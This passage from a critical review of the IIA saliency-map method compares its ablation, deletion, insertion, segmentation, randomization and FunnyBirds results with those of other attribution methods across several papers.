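| ViT-Base | Last layer only | 18.19 | 41.66 | 39.62 | 22.90 |
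| ViT-Base | Image and second-to-last layer | 14.76 | 50.24 | 38.19 | 25.64 |
| ViT-Base | IIA2 | 13.12 | 50.49 | 31.08 | 28.97 |

IIA2 did better than either single-path version on all eight measures and on both models, which is good evidence that the two paths work best together. On ResNet101, the last-layer version, which fades the activations, beat the image-only version on seven of the eight measures. On ViT-Base, the image-only version won on six, and the last-layer version was ahead only on the two information curves. Barkan and colleagues conclude that fading the activations is better than fading the image, but their results support this only for ResNet101.

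The ablation lacks a version with no path, which would apply IIA's formula once, to the real image and its real activations. Without that version, the tests can't show how much of the improvement comes from averaging and how much from the formula being averaged. Grad-CAM is a rough substitute. On ResNet101, it beat the image-only version on seven measures and the last-layer version on six, even though it has no path. Layer-CAM is closer to IIA's formula because it also multiplies each activation by its own gradient, but it discards negative gradients and includes the activation only once. IIA2 beat Layer-CAM on all eight measures, which shows that the method as a whole is an improvement, but not that the paths are responsible for it.

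The version that fades the second-to-last layer had the best deletion score (10.32) and the best positive perturbation score of any method on ResNet101. On the other six measures it was worse than IIA2, in some cases by a wide margin. Its average drop was three times as high as IIA2's and slightly worse than even IG's 36.51.

Barkan and colleagues attribute this split to resolution. ResNet101's second-to-last layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so each value covers a quarter as much of the image as a value in the last layer's 7 by 7 grid. A finer map can pick out the decisive pixels without their irrelevant surroundings, so the class probability falls faster when the tester removes those pixels. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes the same trade-off for a different explanation method. That method's deletion score improved as its maps became sharper, while spread-out maps did better on insertion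 from a black image because they also revealed useful secondary information. This trade-off would also explain why IG's speckled maps did reasonably well on deletion and badly on insertion.

The transformer results fit this account. ViT-Base has the same number of patches in every layer, so moving to the second-to-last layer gains no resolution, and IIA2 scored best on all eight measures for that model. But in ResNet101 the two layers also contain different features, so resolution may not be the whole explanation. Shrinking the 14 by 14 map to 7 by 7 and scoring it again would help test this, but Barkan and colleagues do not report doing so. Either way, someone who chose a version of IIA by its deletion score alone would pick one that does worse than IG on average drop.

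### Segmentation and example images

Segmentation tests measure how well a map matches a hand-drawn outline of the object. Barkan and colleagues used 4,276 images from ImageNet, 5,000 from COCO and 1,449 from PASCAL VOC. COCO and PASCAL VOC are standard collections of photographs with outlined objects. On the CNNs, they compared IIA only with the methods that had performed best in the earlier tests.

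IIA again scored highest in most cases, usually by a point or two. With ConvNext on the ImageNet images, IIA3 reached 61.57 on mean intersection over union, the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover together. Ablation-CAM was next with 58.42. Ablation-CAM did beat IIA3 with DenseNet201 on COCO, labelling 64.51% of pixels correctly compared with 64.45%, but IIA2 scored higher than both with 64.68%.

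These scores are weak evidence of faithfulness, and Barkan and colleagues caution that better segmentation does not necessarily mean better explanation. Petsiuk and colleagues had earlier pointed out that if a network recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a faithful map should highlight the road, but a test based on the car's outline counts that as an error.

The "subjective evaluations" mentioned in the paper's introduction are example images, not a study with human participants. Barkan and colleagues say they chose the examples at random, and argue that IIA3's maps locate the objects most accurately. In a picture of an accordion, IIA3 mostly highlights the instrument, while Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM highlight other parts of the scene. Such pictures can reveal gross failures, but they are a poor guide to faithfulness. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues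 (2018) showed that an edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces images strikingly similar to some attribution maps.

### Randomization checks

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks to catch methods that behave like edge detectors. In the first, the tester replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. In the second, the tester trains a copy of the network on images with shuffled labels, so it has to memorise the labels, and compares its maps with the normal network's.

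Barkan and colleagues ran both checks on IIA3 with VGG-19, an older CNN that is not among their five main models. They randomized the weights from the last layer backwards, up to 16 layers, and then randomized one layer at a time. They compared the maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank all the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Averaged over 50,000 images, the correlation with the original map fell substantially as they randomized more layers, and it was low whichever single layer they randomized. The correlation was also very low between maps from the network trained on real labels and maps from the one trained on shuffled labels.

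IIA3 therefore passes, which shows that its maps do not depend only on the image. Its main rival, Grad-CAM, also passed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. The methods that failed were Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it moves back through the network, and its combination with Grad-CAM.

A lower correlation doesn't mean a better method either. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues proved that maps of pure noise get nearly ideal results on a common version of the first check, because two unrelated noise patterns have nothing in common. They also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure. For example, if the early layers filter out a patch of grass, the patch stays irrelevant however the later layers change. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomization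 check but clearly beat IG in a test that covered up parts of the image.

Rank correlation can also overstate how much a map has changed. Adebayo and colleagues found that IG's correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers, yet the outline of a bird remained visible in IG's maps. The randomization had scrambled the signs of the scores but not their sizes, so the correlation stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs. Barkan and colleagues do not state whether they did the same.

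A pass on VGG-19 may not carry over to other networks either. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the results of these checks depend on the implementation, architecture and dataset. Apart from VGG-19, Barkan and colleagues show only single examples from ResNet50 and LeNet-5, which are also CNNs. They report no randomization check for the transformer version of IIA, which uses a different formula.

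## How has IIA fared in later research?

The scores cited so far all come from IIA's developers, so independent tests would be especially valuable, but there are few. Most later papers that test IIA share authors with the original, and in those papers IIA still ranks at or near the top.

### Tests by other groups

The most detailed outside comparison comes from Liao, Gao and Zhang (2025) at Griffith University in Australia. Their paper, *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer*, proposed a method called DAAM. For each block of a vision transformer, DAAM takes the classification token's attention to every image patch, multiplies it by the information that the patch supplies, and weights the result by its effect on the class score. It then adds the results across blocks. DAAM uses only the real image and has no path, so if it does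 as well as IIA, IIA's averaging may not be worth the extra computation.

DAAM's reported scores are slightly better than IIA3's. It beat IIA3 in 19 of 24 comparisons, which covered six measures, two models (ViT-Base and ViT-Small) and two choices of class. The margins were under one point except on average drop and confidence increase, where DAAM led by up to 4.6 points. IIA3 did better on deletion with ViT-Base, scoring 12.38 for the true class against DAAM's 13.21 (lower is better).

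However, Liao and colleagues probably copied the old scores, including IIA's, from the 2023 paper and added their own. All 24 of IIA's scores on ViT-Base match that paper to two decimal places. So do nearly all the scores on ViT-Small, and the exceptions look like typing errors (36.40 has become 36.04, for instance). The table even repeats the odd average drop of 64.72 for Generic Attention Explainability. If the scores were copied, the comparison is fair only if the two set-ups match. Liao and colleagues state that they followed the 2023 set-up, but also that their quantitative analysis covers only correctly classified images. The second statement can't be true of this table, because DAAM's scores for the predicted and true classes differ, and they would be identical if the model were always right.

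Liao and colleagues ran IIA's released code to make example pictures for DeiT-Small, a transformer that the 2023 tests did not include. The code therefore works outside the original group, but a few pictures do not reproduce the scores.

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists seven scores for IIA that may come from other independent runs, but it doesn't name the source papers. One is an insertion score of 25.34 on ImageNet, about half of what IIA scored in 2023. This score may come from *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025), since Wizwand's page *Feature Importance Assessment on ImageNet-R (test)* lists results for that paper's method, CoIBA, under the same task name. On that page, CoIBA has lower insertion scores and higher deletion scores than an older method, the reverse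 of what developers normally report for a new method. The scores may therefore be defined differently than usual, so 25.34 can't be taken as a bad result for IIA without finding its source.

Another Wizwand entry gives IIA an "accuracy" of 97.6 on FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-generated birds. *OMENN* (2024) defines accuracy on this benchmark as the percentage of images the classifier gets right. If Wizwand uses the same definition, the figure measures the classifier, not IIA's maps.

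### Later tests by IIA's developers

Three of IIA's five developers tested it on CNNs again when they introduced ConEx, a method that combines an attribution map with maps of recognisable features such as "yellow beak" (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026). They compared ConEx with eight other methods, including IIA, on ResNet50, DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt-Base, using ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs. IIA came second to ConEx on insertion and deletion in all six combinations of network and dataset.

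These tests also included three methods missing from the 2023 comparison: RISE, SHAP and Score-CAM. SHAP, which is based on game theory, had the worst insertion and deletion scores in all six combinations. Score-CAM uses each activation map as a mask and weights it by its effect on the class score. On ImageNet with ResNet50, the scores of the other main methods were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
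|---|---|---|
| IG | 11.54 | 49.12 |
| RISE | 13.26 | 53.96 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.74 | 54.81 |
| Score-CAM | 11.97 | 56.92 |
| IIA | 9.53 | 58.03 |
| ConEx | 8.49 | 59.11 |

IIA leads Grad-CAM by 3.2 points on insertion here, compared with 0.31 on ResNet101 in 2023. It leads Score-CAM by less, between 0.5 and 1.7 points across the six combinations. RISE scored below Grad-CAM, although it scored higher in Petsiuk and colleagues' own tests, which started insertion from a blurred image.

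A second table in *ConEx* gives IIA an insertion score of 58.39 for the same network and dataset. The two tables' scores differ by 0.36, which is more than IIA3's lead over Grad-CAM on ResNet101 in 2023, so a lead that small may disappear if the test is repeated.

In an earlier paper, *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued that a user often wants to know why the network chose "sports car" over "convertible", or why it classified the image as a car at all. They designed four measures for evaluating maps on such questions. One starts with a map of the features that favour one class over a similar one, removes the highest-scored pixels, and tracks the difference between the two class probabilities. The other three work similarly, but with groups of classes, such as cars and trucks.

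In tests by Elisha, Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet and COCO, IIA came first on all four measures with every network. On ImageNet with ResNet50, for example, it scored 25.07 on the measure that compares two classes, and Grad-CAM came next with 22.64. This comparison is less direct than the 2023 one because the researchers had to adapt some of the methods to the new questions.

On CDROP, an existing measure of how well a map separates two classes, IIA came third behind Score-CAM and Grad-CAM on both CNNs and all three datasets. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues concluded that CDROP was at fault, partly for technical reasons such as the way it adjusts for maps that mark only a small area. They also argued that the result was inconsistent with IIA's focused maps, but this argument is circular because it assumes that those maps are good explanations.

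### DIX, BEE and Soft Local Completeness

The same researchers have also developed other methods. DIX, which they published in 2023 alongside IIA, drops the path through the image and fades only internal layers, each along its own path. BEE, which Barkan, Elisha and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, varies the reference, whereas IIA uses one fixed rule for it in each type of network. BEE also adapts the map to the measure used to judge it.

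SLOC, the method in *Soft Local Completeness*, hides random patches of the image instead of following a path. It records the network's response to what is left and adjusts the map until the scores of the visible patches add up to roughly that response. If the probability of "great grey owl" stays at 0.8 when a mask hides the background, the scores in the visible part have to add up to roughly 0.8, which leaves almost nothing for the background. SLOC repeats the adjustment 500 times with many masks.

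*Soft Local Completeness* cites IIA but tests SLOC against DIX. On DenseNet201, with 10,000 ImageNet images, DIX scored 52.43 on insertion, well below Grad-CAM's 57.95. It was also worse than Grad-CAM on negative perturbation and both information curves, but better on deletion (10.36 against 13.04) and positive perturbation. Similarly, the version of IIA that fades the image and the second-to-last layer had done well on deletion but less well elsewhere on ResNet101.

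These scores are for DIX and can't be used as IIA's. IIA3 had a small lead over Grad-CAM on the same type of network in 2023. The DIX scores show, however, that fading internal layers does not guarantee an advantage over Grad-CAM, even in tests by the method's developers.

A method can raise its scores by using the test metrics to choose its maps. One version of SLOC tracks the insertion score minus the deletion score as it adjusts the map for an image, then returns the map with the best result. On DenseNet201, this raised the insertion score from 60.53 to 65.79, a larger gain than most of the differences between rival methods in the IIA paper.

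### How far can deletion and insertion support a ranking?

Every deletion test has to replace the removed pixels with something. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of replacement matters. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images. In some tests they set the pixels to a single value, such as zero or the mean. In others they added noise, shuffled nearby pixels, or kept only part of the image's frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement, both on ResNet50 and on a vision transformer.

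The problem occurs even in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Take one pixel with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and another with a value of 0.1 and a weight of 5. Setting them to zero lowers the score by 0.9 and 0.5, so the first pixel matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by 0.5 and 2.5 on average, so the second matters more. IG with a zero reference gives the pixels 0.9 and 0.5, which suits the first test, while the plain gradient gives them 1 and 5, which suits the second. Picard and colleagues proved that for linear models, IG and RISE are among the best possible methods when the replacement is zero, and the plain gradient is among the best when it is uniform noise.

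Barkan and colleagues set removed pixels to zero, the choice that favours IG in this proof. It does not favour IIA in the same way, because IIA's extra factor of the activation can rank positions differently from their contributions. The choice of zero would therefore not explain a lead for IIA over IG in a linear model. Real networks are not linear, so another replacement value might still shrink or increase the lead.

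Insertion rankings looked much more stable across 11 replacements, but Picard and colleagues found a different fault. Insertion starts from an image containing only the replacement, and 80% of the final score builds up while the image is still very unlike a normal photograph. They measured this by comparing the network's internal features for the altered image with those for ordinary images. A method does well if it quickly restores something the network can recognise, which probably favours coarse maps. The starting image also isn't neutral, because the network confidently predicted some class for most of the replacements they examined.

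None of the replacements they tested both removed information well and kept the images realistic. They proposed a new one, an image optimised so that the features in the network's second-to-last layer are zero, and reported that it balanced the two aims better.

Deletion results can also differ between papers for less obvious reasons. The scores below are all for ImageNet and come from papers that share authors with the IIA paper.

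| Source | Network | IG | Grad-CAM | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet101 | 13.46 | 13.63 | 12.16 (IIA3) |
| *Soft Local Completeness*, 2025 | DenseNet201 | 11.20 | 13.04 | not tested |
| Elisha and colleagues, 2025 | ResNet50 | 18.45 | 14.73 | 11.41 |
| Elisha and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet50 | 11.54 | 12.74 | 9.53 |

On ResNet50, IG is 3.7 points worse than Grad-CAM in one paper and 1.2 points better in the other. The set-ups may differ in the images, the step size or the trained weights, but reading only one of the papers would give a false idea of how reliably the test separates the two methods. IIA beats both in every row that includes it, so its ranking is more consistent than theirs.

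A further problem with the transformer results is that Barkan and colleagues left IG out of their main comparison. They included it only in the ablation on ViT-Base, where IIA2 and IIA3 did best. *Learn to Rank* (2026) suggests that IG should have been in the main comparison. With black as the replacement, IG scored 50.6 on insertion for the predicted class, close to two methods designed for transformers, LeGrad (51.9) and ViT-CX (52.7). A third transformer method, listed as "Trans-Att.", reached 53.8, but IG beat it on average drop, 26.5 to 29.7. *Learn to Rank* did not test IIA, but that is no evidence that IIA would have done badly. Its scores also can't be compared directly with those from 2023, because absolute values depend on the model and on how the testers prepare the images.

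No method came first on every measure in *Learn to Rank* either. The slower version of the paper's own method, AHA, had the best deletion and insertion scores, while a rival, TIS, had the best scores for average drop and confidence increase. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), localization scores, which compare maps with outlines of objects, separated the methods clearly, but faithfulness scores did not.

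The evidence for IIA goes beyond deletion and insertion, since the 2023 paper used eight measures and IIA3 led on nearly all of them. But as *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* explains, such tests generally mask the image according to the map and measure how the prediction changes. Six of the eight measures reduce parts of the image towards zero, either by removing pixels or by multiplying the image by its map.

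The two information curves give better evidence for IIA because they start from a blurred image. On ResNet101, IIA3 beat the best comparison method by about three points on each curve for the true class. Blurred images are also unusual inputs for the network, but a lead that appears with both zeroed and blurred pixels is less likely to depend on the choice of replacement. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues also tried blur, noise and other replacements with their four new measures, and report that the trends stayed the same. The segmentation tests don't use masking, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness.

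### FunnyBirds

FunnyBirds avoids the problem of unnatural images by including birds with altered parts in the network's training data. Each bird has five parts: a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. A tester can remove a whole part and measure how much the class score changes, which gives that part a known importance to compare with the map.

The *ConEx* paper reports FunnyBirds scores for IIA on 500 images from 50 classes, using a ResNet50. The benchmark uses "completeness" in its own sense, to mean that a map covers all the important parts. "Correctness" means that the map highlights only important parts, and "contrastivity" means that it distinguishes between classes.

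| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Score-CAM | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| IIA | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

IIA beat Grad-CAM on all three scores, most clearly on contrastivity. Ablation-CAM beat IIA on completeness and correctness, although IIA had beaten it on insertion and deletion in the same paper. IIA's lead in masking tests therefore does not fully carry over to a test designed to avoid those tests' main weakness.

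DIX gained even less. In *Soft Local Completeness*, it had a combined FunnyBirds score of 0.72 on ResNet50, the same as Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM, while SLOC scored 0.78. On ViT-Base, DIX and Transformer Attribution both scored 0.87, and SLOC scored 0.88.

Rankings on the benchmark are inconsistent. In *Soft Local Completeness*, Grad-CAM had a higher combined score than Ablation-CAM (0.72 versus 0.70), but in *ConEx*, Ablation-CAM beat Grad-CAM on all three scores with the same type of network. IIA and Ablation-CAM differ by only 0.02 on both completeness and correctness, which is too little to settle which is better.
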